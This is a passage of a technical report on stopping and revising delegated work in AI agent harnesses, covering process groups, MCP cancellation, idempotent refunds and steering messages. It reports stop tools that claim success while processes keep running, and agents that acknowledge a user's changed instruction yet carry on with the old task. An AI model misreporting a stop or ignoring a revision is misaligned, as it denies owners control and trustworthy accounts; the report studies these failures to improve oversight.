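A harness can't always send a signal to the machine doing the work. In Temporal, a platform for long-running workflows, the functions that do the work are called *activities*, and they may run on computers that can't be reached from outside. Temporal's server never opens connections to those computers and has to wait for them to contact it.

A long activity therefore sends *heartbeats*, short reports that it is still running. In Temporal's long-standing design, the activity learns about a cancellation from the reply to a heartbeat, so an activity that sends no heartbeats runs to its end even if somebody cancels it. If A1's closures ran as an activity that sent a heartbeat every 30 seconds, a cancellation could arrive up to 30 seconds late, and A1 could close 15 more accounts. Reporting after every account may not cut the delay to 2 seconds,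 because Temporal's libraries limit how often they send heartbeats. The activity's code also has to respond when the cancellation arrives.

The harness can cancel a hundred such workers at once, but each one receives the cancellation only at its next heartbeat. The heartbeat interval is therefore the gap between stop checks in the calculation above.

A broken connection is harder to handle. After a while without heartbeats, the server treats the worker as failed, but the worker may still be running normally and closing accounts. To be safe, a worker that can't deliver its heartbeats should stop by itself, as it would when a lease runs out.

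### Why killing a command can leave its children running

Agents usually run commands through a *shell*, the program that interprets command lines. The harness starts the shell, the shell starts the export script, and the script may start other programs. A signal sent to one process reaches only that process, so if the harness kills the shell, the script can keep running as an orphan. The same thing can happen on Windows. Git had this problem too, and a helper process might still complete the upload after a user killed a `git push`.

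Signalling the whole process group reaches more of a command's descendants. processx, a library for running other programs from the R language, puts each command into a new session, which also creates a new group, and can then kill the whole group. But a descendant that starts its own session leaves the group and survives. Programs meant to run as background services often do this on purpose.

Looking for the children one by one isn't reliable either. When a process dies, the operating system gives its children a new parent, so the link back to the original command is gone. A process can also start another child while the search is under way.

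On Linux, *control groups* solve most of this. Every process belongs to one, its children start in the same group, and starting a new session doesn't take a process out of it. Recent versions of Linux can kill everything in a control group, including any groups nested inside it, with one instruction. Windows has a similar feature called *job objects*. They can also end every process in the job when the harness crashes, because Windows then closes the harness's connection to the job.

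| What the harness kills | What ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| One process | That process | Its children |
| A process group | Every process in the group | Any process that started its own session |
| A control group or a job object | Every process in it | Work that another program started on the command's behalf |

The last entry matters for agents. If the export script uses Docker to start a container, Docker's background service starts it, so the container isn't in the script's control group. The 02:00 check won't be in that group either, because the scheduler will start it.

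Control groups can be nested to match the agent tree. If A's commands ran in one group and A1's in a group inside it, killing A's group would end both sets of commands and leave B's running. If the whole session shared a single group, the harness would have to kill every agent's commands or none of them.

None of this helps if the code that should kill the command isn't in place yet when the stop arrives:

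```
start the command
                     # a stop here leaves the command running
on stop: kill the command's group
wait for the command
```

In Joshi's example, a harness that dies after locking its session but before setting up its signal handlers leaves its command running and the lock in place. JavaScript's abort signals have a similar gap, because cleanup code attached after the signal has fired never runs. The code has to attach its cleanup and then check whether the signal has already fired.

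### Evidence from ordinary software

Sethi and colleagues searched the issue trackers of 13 popular open-source systems, mostly databases and other server software, for reports about cancelling tasks. They found 156 bugs and 62 requests to make something cancellable. Thirty of the requests were about work that had become useless, for example because the user had disconnected. In 28, users simply wanted to be able to cancel the work. The remaining 4 were meant to let less important work make way for more urgent work.

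The bugs were spread over every stage of a cancellation:

| Stage | Share of the 156 bugs | What such a bug could look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to cancel, and when | About a third | The harness cancels A but overlooks the export |
| Passing the request on | About a quarter | A never gives A1 its cancellation token |
| Carrying it out | About a third | A1's tool ignores the token, or ends without restoring what it changed |

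Another 9 bugs had unrelated causes. Where a report described the symptoms, they included data loss and wrong information for the user.

They also wrote programs to search the systems' latest code for five common mistakes, such as loops that never test for an interrupt and functions that accept a token and ignore it, and found about 200 matches. Smith had complained about ignored tokens in C# four years earlier, and the matches suggest that the problem wasn't limited to his examples. A match may not cause a failure in practice, though.

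The study can't show how often cancellation fails, because nobody knows how many cancellations succeeded. Sethi and colleagues think the true number of bugs is higher than the reports suggest, since cancellation code is hard to test. The study also can't show whether killing tasks would have worked better, because every cancellation in it was cooperative. Killing would stop a task that ignores requests, but it wouldn't help if the system chose the wrong task, and it would make half-changed data harder to restore.

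### Evidence from coding agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how three coding agents stop a background task. They replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls, and afterwards inspected the machine to find out what was still running. Each agent had five runs, and each gave the same result every time:

| Agent | What happened to the background task |
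|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | The stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running as an orphan |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | The agent sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session, and the task stopped |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | The agent could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them |

Five runs of a script are enough to show that the fault exists in that version, but they are weak evidence of how other versions or other kinds of command behave. Li and colleagues calculate that, if runs can vary, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

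Li and colleagues trace the unreliable stops to identifiers that refer to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. They recommend that a task's identifier cover the process and all its descendants, which a control group would make possible on Linux.

In Joshi's Ctrl-C test, a command also kept running after the harness had reported it as aborted. The harness sent no further requests to the model, so the stop did end the agent's loop. When Joshi interrupted the model's reply instead of a command, the run ended at once.

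The harness's time limits had the same weakness. In one run, a command with a 3-second limit came back as "timed out", then finished its work anyway and held up the turn for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, a process that a tool had started was still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long these processes lasted.

These tests don't show that killing works better than asking. Ctrl-C, a request that a program can ignore, worked every time in Codex CLI. In Claude Code and in Joshi's harness, the stop ended only the harness's loop or its record of the work, and the process doing the work kept running. A kill aimed at the same target would have failed too.

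Frontside (2026), which makes a JavaScript library for structured concurrency, describes the same mistake in ordinary programs. A program may keep writing to a log or holding a network port after a call to `abort()` has returned.

ConnectOnion discards late results from cancelled work so they can't change the agent's state, and makes each tool responsible for ending the processes and connections it opened. The framework's test for this starts a real process, sends a stop, and checks that the process no longer exists. These protections don't cover tools that a program calls directly on the same machine, which still run the old way.

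### What the harness can safely kill

Programs should be safe to kill at any moment, because a power cut or a crash doesn't send SIGTERM first. The export script can write to a temporary file and give it its final name only when the export is complete. Then, if the harness kills the script's control group without a grace period, the owner won't mistake a partial export for a complete one. Losing B's unfinished report would also matter little, so the harness can end B's loop at its next stop check without waiting for B to wrap up.

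A1's command needs more care. If closing an account means changing several records in the shop's own database, the command can change them in one transaction, so that a kill can't leave an account half closed. The worst result of a kill is then a missing log entry, and the transaction could include the log entry too. The harness should still ask the command to stop first, because a few seconds are enough for it to finish cleanly, and kill it if it is still running when the grace period ends.

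That protection covers only the shop's own database. If another company runs the customers' subscriptions, no transaction covers both closing the account and cancelling the subscription, so a kill can still happen between the two. Even a command that ends itself may do so without confirmation that the other company has acted on its last request.

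## Requests already sent to other systems

The harness sent the $40 refund request just before the owner said "stop". It can't kill a program on the payment company's computers, and a new version number doesn't affect a request that the company has already accepted. The harness can only send a cancellation request, and it may never receive a reply.

### Four orders of events

Suppose the company spends 3 seconds checking a refund and pays at the end of the check. What the stop achieves depends on the order of events:

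| Order of events | At the payment company | What the harness receives | Does the customer get $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before arrival | The connection closes while the request is still on its way, and the request never arrives | Nothing | No |
| Cancelled during processing | The cancellation arrives 2 seconds into the check, and the company drops the refund | Often nothing | No |
| Completed first | The company pays at 3 seconds, and the cancellation arrives at 4 | A late confirmation, or nothing | Yes |
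| Reply lost | The company pays and confirms, but the connection fails | Nothing | Yes |

The harness may get no reply in all four cases, although in two of them the customer has the money. Asking the company what happened may not help at once, because the question or its answer can get lost too. This is the two generals problem, in which no fixed number of messages over an unreliable connection can guarantee that both sides agree on what happened. Most connections recover, so the harness can usually find out later, but it can't guarantee the owner an answer at the moment of the stop.

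The harness can guarantee that the receiving company never gets a request only by deleting it while it is still in the harness's own queue.

### The cancellation notice in MCP

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness contains a *client*, which sends each tool call as a request to a *server*, the program that offers the tool. In the shop, the refund tool could be a server that passes refunds on to the payment company.

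Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) defines a notice, `notifications/cancelled`, that carries the ID of the request and, if the client wishes, a reason. The standard uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for free choices. Few of its cancellation rules are requirements:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The server gets a cancellation for a request in progress | It should stop, free the resources and send no response |
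| The server can't cancel the request, or has finished it | It may ignore the cancellation |
| The server doesn't recognise the request's ID | It may ignore the cancellation |
| A response arrives after the client has cancelled | The client should ignore it |
| The cancellation and the response cross on the way | Both sides must cope with this |

The server doesn't reply to the notice, so the client can't distinguish a server that stopped from one that ignored it.

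Because of the rule about unknown IDs, a server may ignore a cancellation notice that arrives before the request, then pay the refund when the request arrives. A server could prevent this by storing the IDs of early cancellations and refusing requests with those IDs, but MCP doesn't require it.

The rule about late responses is sensible for a search, because nobody wants the results after the stop. But a late response to a refund request may be the only evidence that the company paid. The harness should log that response and tell the owner about it, without letting it trigger further work.

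MCP also recommends a time limit on every request, after which the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. A client may restart the clock whenever the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum. Because of the time limit, the refund's outcome can be unknown even if nobody says "stop". If the limit is 30 seconds and the payment company takes 35, the harness stops waiting 5 seconds before the customer gets the money.

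A cancellation also has to reach any outside system the MCP server has called. If the refund tool stops waiting for the payment company but doesn't cancel the refund there, the company will still pay it. MCP covers only the connection between the harness and the tool, so the tool's author has to make the tool pass the cancellation on.

### When a dropped connection counts as a cancellation

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol is 2026-07-28, which the project released on that date with updated libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's roadmap now schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

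The July revision made a lost connection count as a cancellation. Under the November 2025 rules, a server answering over the web was not supposed to treat a disconnection that way, because connections can drop for many other reasons. A client that wanted to cancel had to send the cancellation notice. Servers could number the messages in a response so that a client could reconnect and collect the rest. One proposal for that design also let a server close the connection on purpose once it had sent such a number, and the client would treat this as a network failure and reconnect.

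Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client cancels a request by closing its *response stream*, the connection over which the server sends its answer. The server must treat the closing as a cancellation, should stop work as soon as practical and must not send anything more about the request.

| | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling over the web | Send a notice | Close the response stream |
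| Cancelling on the same machine | Send a notice | Send a notice |
| Accidental disconnection | Not a cancellation | Counts as a cancellation |
| After a broken stream | The client can reconnect, if the server supports it | The client has to send a new request |
| Who may cancel | Either side | The client (a server may only end a subscription to updates) |

The change follows from making the protocol *stateless*. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so a service can spread requests over many machines that share no memory. A separate cancellation notice could reach a machine that never received the original request. Closing the response stream avoids this problem because the stream is already connected to the machine handling the request.

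Treating a closed connection as a stop is a good rule. If the harness crashes, the operating system closes its connections, and the servers can detect that the client is gone. The rule doesn't work as well if a laptop loses its Wi-Fi, because the server may get no signal until it next tries to send something.

Treating a lost connection as a stop causes more trouble for slow work. The standard encourages servers to send empty messages that keep long-lived streams open, because programs between the client and the server may close a connection that has been quiet for too long. Without these messages, a tool that works silently for several minutes might lose its connection and be told to stop, although the owner never asked for that.

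The greatest danger with the refund is paying it twice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken stream loses the request, and the client must issue it again under a new ID. If the company pays but the stream breaks before the confirmation arrives, the second request looks like a different refund, and the customer may get $80.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript client still opens 2025-style connections unless a developer opts in to the new revision. On a 2025-style connection, closing the stream without sending a cancellation notice doesn't cancel the request. So a harness has to check which revision a connection uses before it reports a cancellation.

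### What the libraries do with a cancellation

The same tool can respond differently to a lost connection depending on how its developer runs the server. According to the documentation for MCP's C# library, stateless mode ties a tool's cancellation token to the web request, so a lost connection cancels the token. In stateful mode, the server keeps a *session* that spans several requests, and the token lasts as long as the session. The refund tool therefore keeps running after a lost connection until a cancellation notice arrives or the session ends.

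In both modes, the tool still has to use the token. The C# library's sample tool passes the token to each one-second wait, so the tool stops within about a second.

The Ruby library never kills a tool. According to its documentation, a tool has to opt in to receiving the object that holds the cancellation token, then check the token in its work loop or at a safe point. Tools that don't opt in work as before. Cancelling a tool call interrupts any request the tool has sent back to the client, but only over the web. If the server is on the same machine, the request has to finish first.

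When a Ruby tool notices a cancellation, the library discards its response. The place where the tool checks therefore matters a great deal:

```
refund_tool(order, amount):
    if cancelled: end here          # nothing has happened yet
    ask the payment company to pay
    save the company's answer       # no check before this line
    return the answer
```

If the tool checked for cancellation between making the payment and saving the result, it could pay the customer and then discard the only record of the payment. The server isn't supposed to respond to a cancelled request, so the tool should save the result where the harness can look it up.

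### Cancelling long jobs

A lost connection now cancels an ordinary request, so a long job has to be handled differently. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an extension in which a server can respond to a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status periodically, and can resume checking after a crash if it has saved the ID.

To cancel a task, the client sends `tasks/cancel` with the task's ID. The server must acknowledge the request, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may stay `working` for a while, and it may still end as `completed` if it finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

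The earlier design, in the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol, required a server to mark the task `cancelled` before it replied, and to keep that status even if the work ran to completion. A refund could have been marked `cancelled` even though the customer had the money. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the new design, gives a more practical reason for the change. A separate worker often decides whether and when to honour a cancellation, so a status returned at once would in many cases only repeat what the client's next status check shows. Under the new design, the server's reply only acknowledges the request, and a client that wants the real status has to ask for it.

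The extension lets a client stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. For a refund, the harness should keep checking the task until it reaches a final status, then read the result. A task can be marked `completed` even when its tool reported an error, such as the payment company refusing the refund.

A server may delete a task once its stated lifetime is over (an hour in the extension's main example), so an owner who asks about it the next morning may get "task not found". The July revision removed the function for listing tasks, because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which client, so if the reply with the task ID gets lost, the harness can't identify the task to cancel it. According to Model Context Protocol, support for the extension also varies between clients.

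MCP now has several ways for a server to report that it isn't finished, and its maintainers worry in the roadmap that these methods won't share a cancellation model.

### How other interfaces compare

The *Agent2Agent* protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents that belong to different organisations. The caller asks the remote agent to cancel a task by its ID, and gets back either the task's current state or an error if the agent can't cancel it. Cancellation isn't guaranteed to succeed. The remote agent also doesn't expose its tools or subagents, so the owner can't verify a reported state of `canceled`.

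gRPC, a system for calling functions on other computers, lets the caller cancel a call or give it a deadline. When the deadline passes, the caller gets the status `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED`, even if the server has finished the work successfully. The two sides decide separately whether a call succeeded, and they can disagree. gRPC doesn't undo changes made before a cancellation, and the server's code has to stop any other work it started for the call. In Go and Java, a server that calls another server passes the deadline on by default. It sends the time remaining instead of a time of day, which avoids the problem with disagreeing clocks that Nelson's expiry times had.

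OpenAI lets a program request a model's response in *background mode* and cancel it later by its ID. Cancelling twice is harmless because the second call returns the final response. To cancel an ordinary response, a program closes the connection. Both methods apply only to work at OpenAI, so the harness has to cancel any tool call it has already started separately.

| Interface | How the caller cancels | What the caller gets back | If the connection drops |
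|---|---|---|---|
| MCP request over the web (July 2026) | Closes the response stream | Nothing | Counts as a cancellation |
| MCP task | Sends `tasks/cancel` | An acknowledgement | The task continues |
| A2A task | Sends a cancel request | The task's state, or an error | The task continues |
| gRPC call | Cancels the call, or its deadline passes | A status decided on the caller's side | The call fails, and the server should stop |
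| OpenAI background response | Sends a cancel request | The response and its status | The response continues |

None of these interfaces is guaranteed to undo anything. A2A and OpenAI return a status immediately, which makes them a little easier to use after a stop, but the status covers only the remote system's own work. If a remote agent had already passed the refund to a payment company, its task could be marked `canceled` while the company still paid the refund.

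### Finding out, repeating and reversing

When a cancellation fails or gets no answer, the harness can first check with the payment company whether the refund exists. This works only if the request carried a reference that the shop chose, such as an order number, since the company's own reference would have been in the missing reply. If the company finds no refund, the request may still be on its way, so the harness should check again after the longest plausible delay.

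The harness could also send the request again with an *idempotency key*, an identifier under which the receiver saves the result. A second request with the same key returns the saved result without paying again. The harness has to choose the key and record it before the first attempt. If it makes a new key each time the model requests the refund, the key prevents duplicate payments after network faults, but not when the model requests the same refund twice. A key built from the order and the refund's purpose works in both cases, as long as a genuine second refund gets a different key.

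If the receiver deletes idempotency keys after 24 hours, retrying a payment on the third day charges the payer again. MCP requires a new request ID for each repeated request, so that ID can't serve as the key. The key has to be passed as an ordinary tool argument.

The July revision suggests a similar technique for other purposes. A server can create an identifier, or handle, in one call and have the model pass it back in later ones. The refund tool could use this to split its work into `prepare_refund`, which would return a handle without moving any money, and `pay_refund`, which would issue the refund for each handle at most once. Losing the reply to `prepare_refund` would then be harmless, and the harness could safely repeat `pay_refund`.

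After a stop, however, even a retry with an idempotency key can be wrong. The key prevents a refund from being paid twice, but if the first request never arrived, the retry pays a refund that the owner wanted to prevent. The harness should therefore check whether the first request went through instead of repeating it.

A receiver could solve this by accepting cancellations for the same keys:

```
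refund(key, customer, amount):
    in one transaction:
        if the key has a saved result: return it
        credit the customer
        save "paid" under the key
    return "paid"
```

cancel(key):
    in one transaction:
        if the key has a saved result: return it
        save "cancelled" under the key
    return "cancelled"
```

If the refund comes first, `cancel` returns "paid"; otherwise the receiver refuses the refund when it arrives. The harness can repeat `cancel` until it gets an answer, and that answer is final. This closes the gap left by MCP's rule on unknown IDs. The shop can build this check into its own tools, but if another company moves the money, only that company can make the check and the payment a single step.

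If the customer already has the money, the refund can only be offset by a new action, called a *compensating action*. Here that means charging the customer $40 again, which may need their consent and can fail if their card has expired. Even a successful charge doesn't restore the earlier state, since the customer may have received two confusing emails and the shop may have paid two fees. Reopening a closed account is easier, while the best compensation for an email is a correction.

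The harness should never try to reverse a request while its outcome is unknown. If the refund never went through, charging the customer would take $40 that they don't owe. The charge would also need its own idempotency key, because its reply could get lost too. The owner's "stop" isn't a request to reverse anything, and the refund may have been correct, so the harness should report it and let the owner decide whether to reverse it.

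### What to tell the model

The model needs to be told how each call ended, because it will use this to decide what to do next and what to tell the owner. When a call has no ordinary result, the harness has to write the message itself. Sema Code uses the placeholder "Cancelled" for tools that never ran, which is accurate. Using it for the refund would be dangerous, because a model could easily interpret it to mean that the customer had not been paid.

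Joshi suggests a text for calls that another agent stopped, in addition to those for calls that did not run or did not finish. A stop also shouldn't look like a refusal to the model. If the owner's stop closes an approval request, a harness may tell the model "denied, do not retry", although nobody refused anything. When work resumes, the model might then skip a refund that the owner still wants.

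In the shop, the texts might be:

| What the harness knows | What the model should read |
|---|---|
| The refund was still in the harness's queue | Did not run. The owner stopped the work, and nobody refused this refund. |
| A1's command ended after 6 accounts | Did not finish. 6 of 20 accounts closed, listed here. |
| The refund left, and no reply came | Outcome unknown. The customer may have the money. Check reference 1182 before repeating. |
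| The company paid before the cancellation arrived | Paid before the cancellation arrived. Do not repeat. |

The phrase "did not finish" is right for A1's command because the harness can read the log and count the accounts. It would be wrong for the refund because it suggests that something was left undone.

To write these texts after a crash, the harness needs a record made beforehand. Joshi's rule is to log any call with side effects before the tool starts, and each result before the user sees it. A logged call without a result may have run, so its outcome is unknown. Joshi's harness hands each entry to the operating system but doesn't force it onto the disk. The entry survives if the harness crashes, but a power cut could erase the only trace of a refund request that had already been sent. For payments, forcing the entry onto the disk is worth the extra fraction of a second.

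A warning in the conversation only works if the model follows it. Joshi describes a stricter option, found in other harnesses, in which the chat accepts no new messages after a crash until the user has acknowledged the lost work. That would be a nuisance after an interrupted search but is reasonable for a payment, though the harness could instead block only further refunds for the same order until it has determined the outcome of the first. It should then add the result to the conversation, because the earlier "outcome unknown" will still be there when the model next reads it.

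## Changing delegated work without cancelling all of it

Suppose that at four o'clock the owner types "keep the report, but leave accounts with a balance alone" instead of "stop". The clean-up should continue under a narrower rule. A's list holds 600 accounts, and 60 have a balance. As before, the message arrives 10 seconds into one of A1's steps, when 5 of that step's 20 accounts are closed.

The harness can cancel everything and start again, cancel only the subagents that the change affects, or leave everything running and send the new instruction to A and A1.

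| Choice | Work lost | Accounts closed under the old rule after the message | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything and restart | A's list, B's draft, the partial export | At most 1, if A1's tool checks for a stop between accounts | The new run repeats something already done, such as the refund |
| Cancel and replace A1 | The rest of A1's step | At most 1, on the same condition | The harness overlooks other work that the change affects |
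| Send the new instruction | None | 15, of which one or two probably have a balance | A1 misreads or ignores it |

Restarting is the easiest choice to get right, because nobody has to work out what the change affects. It's reasonable for short jobs that only read data. For the shop, it throws away good work and risks paying the customer $40 twice.

### Following the dependencies

*Selective cancellation* ends the work that a change invalidates and leaves the rest alone. It needs a record of what each piece of work relies on:

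```
owner's rule      →  A's list  →  A1's closures  →  B's report
owner's rule      →  02:00 check
customer records  →  export
```

The harness starts from whatever changed and follows the arrows:

```
revise(old_rule, new_rule):
    affected = all work that used old_rule, and all work that depends on it
    raise the version number of the affected work
                     # from here on, refuse requests with an old number
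    for each affected task:
        if it has not started:  rewrite its instructions
        if it is running:       cancel it, unless it can be corrected
        if it has finished:     keep whatever new_rule still allows
    start replacements with the new version number
```

A has finished its list, and most of the entries are still good, so A can filter the list instead of rebuilding it. A1 is running, so the harness cancels it and gives a replacement the remaining accounts that have no balance. The 02:00 check hasn't started, so the assistant can rewrite its entry. The export doesn't depend on the rule, so it continues.

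Affected work doesn't always need to be cancelled. B's draft may say that the shop is closing 600 accounts, which is no longer true, but the owner asked to keep the report, so B only needs the new figures.

The accounts A1 has already closed need a separate check. If any had a balance, the harness should list them for the owner, who can decide whether to reopen them.

Late results from the old version need the same care as a late reply about the refund. If A1's command reports 6 closed accounts after the replacement starts, the harness should log them and pass the count to B, but start no more work under the old rule.

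All of this relies on a complete record of dependencies. If nobody recorded that B's report uses A1's closures, B will deliver the old figures. When the harness can't determine whether a change affects a task, it should pause anything that closes accounts or spends money and let drafting and reading continue.

### A manager that edits the plan

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (June 2026) describes a system in which one model, the *manager*, writes the job as a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. Up to four subagents work on it in parallel, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). When a subagent finishes, and sometimes while one is still working, the manager receives the latest results and may edit the graph. It can add subtasks, and rewrite or remove those that haven't started. It can't rewrite a running subtask, only cancel it or leave it running.

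When the manager cancels a subtask, the system records a `[CANCELLED]` marker in place of a result. Subtasks that were waiting for that result then go ahead as if it had arrived. The manager's instructions advise it to disconnect the cancelled subtask from the final summary, so that the marker doesn't end up in the answer. If the manager instead deletes the subtask from the graph, the same edit must also deal with everything that was waiting for that subtask, or the system rejects the edit.

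Letting dependent subtasks go ahead is tolerable when they are collecting flight prices. In the shop, if the manager cancelled A before the list was ready, A1 would start with `[CANCELLED]` in place of its list, and its model might create its own. A harness that changes customers' data should make dependent subtasks wait for the replacement.

The replacement subtask can start from a copy of the cancelled subtask's machine, including its open pages and half-completed forms. This saves time, but the copy could still contain a search filter set under the old rule.

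The manager's instructions discourage cancelling because of slow progress, one failed click or a hunch that another method would work better. Cancelling wastes the time spent setting up the machine, and the partial work doesn't count towards the final answer. If there is spare capacity, the manager can instead start a second attempt that uses a different method, though that would be a bad idea for A1 because two subagents would be closing accounts. Good reasons to cancel include a subagent repeating the same error or reaching the wrong website, or another subagent's finding making the subtask pointless. The last is the closest to a revision, but it comes from the manager's findings, not the user.

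Letting the manager edit the plan seems to help. On 36 desktop tasks with a small model as the subagent, the success rate was 25.0% with no planning, 27.8% with a plan that the manager couldn't change, and 58.3% with a planning budget of 10. But the test measured all kinds of edits together, and added retries could account for the whole gain, so we can't tell from it how much cancelling contributes.

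### Interrupt and rollback

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, builds agents as graphs of steps and saves *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's state from which it can resume. LangChain's *Double texting* describes what its hosted platform can do when a user sends a second message during a run:

| Setting | First run | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Continues | Refused |
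| Enqueue (default) | Continues | Starts a run after the first one ends |
| Interrupt | Halts | Starts a run |
| Rollback | Halts, and the platform reverts it | Starts a run |

By default, if the assistant's run lasted until the clean-up finished, the owner's revision would take effect after the last account had closed.

A program can also cancel a run directly, using either of the last two actions, interrupt or rollback. An interrupt keeps the run and its checkpoints, so work can resume or branch from a saved point, according to LangChain's *Cancel run*. A rollback deletes both, according to LangChain's *Cancel Run*.

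Interrupt is a much better choice than rollback for the shop. Rollback would delete the run's records without reopening any accounts, so the new run would start without LangGraph's record of which accounts A1 had closed. Rollback suits work with no outside effects, such as a draft that nobody has used.

Both actions apply to a whole run, so they can single out a subagent only if it has its own run. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer, sudokpr, asked how to pass a user's cancellation down three levels of agents that ran as separate services. The reply suggested cancelling runs by their identifiers, or cancelling every run in progress across all conversations. The second method would end B and any unrelated work along with A1. To spare B, the shop's program would have to record which runs belong to the clean-up.

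### Messages that wait for the end of a step

*Steering* sends a new instruction to a running agent without ending its work, but the instruction arrives after a delay. In Hermes, the `/steer` command adds the user's text to the result of the current tool call once that call has finished, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. For A1, the text would arrive after the other 15 accounts had closed.

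Text placed in a tool result may also lack authority, because OpenAI's rules tell its models to treat tool results as information, not instructions. GitHub's agent runtime avoids this problem by adding the steering text as a new user message before the next request to the model. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* calls this "best-effort". If the agent's turn ends before the runtime has processed the message, it moves to the queue for the next turn.

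Steering may not reach subagents either. According to OpenClaw's *Steer*, the `/steer` command affects only the active run of the current session, so the change would reach A1 only if the assistant passed it on. OpenClaw also has an `interrupt` mode, which aborts the active run and starts on the newest message.

Steering works best for changes that can wait, such as asking B for a shorter report.

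### Whether agents act on the change

An agent may read a new instruction and still carry on with the old task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 web tasks, using sites such as an online shop and a map. A model rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that together meant the same as the original. An *addition* supplied a missing detail, a *revision* (in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report) corrected a wrong one, and a *retraction* dropped an unnecessary condition. The owner's message about balances would count as an addition.

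By default, the later message arrived 60% of the way through the task. For comparison, other runs never received it, but Zou and colleagues still graded them on the final request. The table gives the success rates calculated from their counts, with the runs that received no update in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
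| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model made some use of the updates, but even the best failed almost half of the tasks. The interruptions didn't necessarily cause those failures. The runs without an update lacked information the agents needed, so they show minimum rather than normal performance. A fairer comparison would give agents the complete request at the start. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

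In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. A1 could similarly reply that it will spare accounts with a balance and then continue with its old list. A replacement with a filtered list avoids this.

Later updates appeared to hurt weaker models more. Haiku's success rate fell from 44% when the update came a fifth of the way through the task to 24% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Opus's rose from 47% to 57%. But some rows of these timing results are identical for different models, including three for Haiku and DeepSeek, which suggests a copying error, so the pattern needs checking.

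### Which actions stay permitted

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that tracks dependencies between permissions instead of tasks. It records what the user has approved, what trusted systems report (such as a current price), and what follows from both. Every entry has a version number and lists the versions of the entries it depends on. When the user changes an instruction, the framework invalidates the entry for that instruction and every entry that depends on it. Just before a tool call that would change data, it checks the relevant entries again and withholds the call if any of them has changed.

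For example, a user approves flights for two passengers and then changes the date for one of them. The approval for the other passenger's flight still stands. If the new flight costs more than the user's limit, the framework prompts the user only about that limit.

In the shop, A1's permission to close an account would depend on the owner's rule and the account's balance. Changing the rule would invalidate the permission for every account still on the list. The framework could then look up the balances and, without asking the owner again, restore permission for accounts that have none. A1 could no longer close the others. If a customer paid money in just after a check, the balance would have a new version and the framework would block the closure.

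Wang and colleagues compared this with discarding all permissions after every change, on 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents completed 80% of tasks without an unsafe change, compared with 64% when all permissions were discarded. With Gemini 3.6 Flash the figures were 72% and 68%, a difference of only two tasks, and with GPT-5.6 Terra there was no difference, so the benefit is clear only for DeepSeek. The gap was much wider, 91.7% against 37.5%, in a scripted test that allowed at most four missing items to be supplied. That test deliberately changed permissions or facts before each action, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter.

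### How the four views handle a revision

Under structured concurrency, the harness can cancel A's scope and open another for the replacement while B continues in its own. But scopes follow which agent started which, and an agent can depend on one that didn't start it. B relies on A1's closures but isn't below A1 in the agent tree, so cancelling A's scope doesn't correct B's report.

Stopping tasks by name already makes it possible to cancel some and keep others, but the agent may miss one that should stop. This is more likely when revising the work than when stopping all of it, because a leftover scheduled check looks normal when most of the work is meant to continue.

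Removing permission can match the revision closely. If the shop's database refuses to close any account with a balance, A1 can keep its old list and will get 60 refusals, or fewer if it has already closed some of those accounts. A rule such as "leave our regulars alone" is harder to write as a database check, so the shop can instead raise the version number for closures and give the new number only to A1's replacement. Closures need a separate version number because raising one number for the whole session would also cut off work that the owner wants to keep.

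Telling the agents works better for revisions than for stops, because a revision has to be interpreted. It takes an agent, not a database, to infer that "keep the report" means B should continue with new figures. The evidence for this view is thin where it matters most, because none of the studies discussed here measured how often a parent passes a user's change on accurately, or how often it leaves out a subagent that needed to know. Zou and colleagues gave the update directly to a single agent, and the permission tests also used single agents. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, the manager changes the plan because of what its subagents find.

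The shop can combine the views by pausing closures as soon as any message from the owner arrives, before a model interprets it. A 20-second pause delays only 10 closures, even if the message turns out to be "thanks", and it gives the assistant time to ask what the owner meant. An account "with a balance" could mean that the shop holds the customer's money or that the customer owes the shop money, and A1's replacement needs to know which before it closes anything.

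## Retries, schedules and restarts that bring stopped work back

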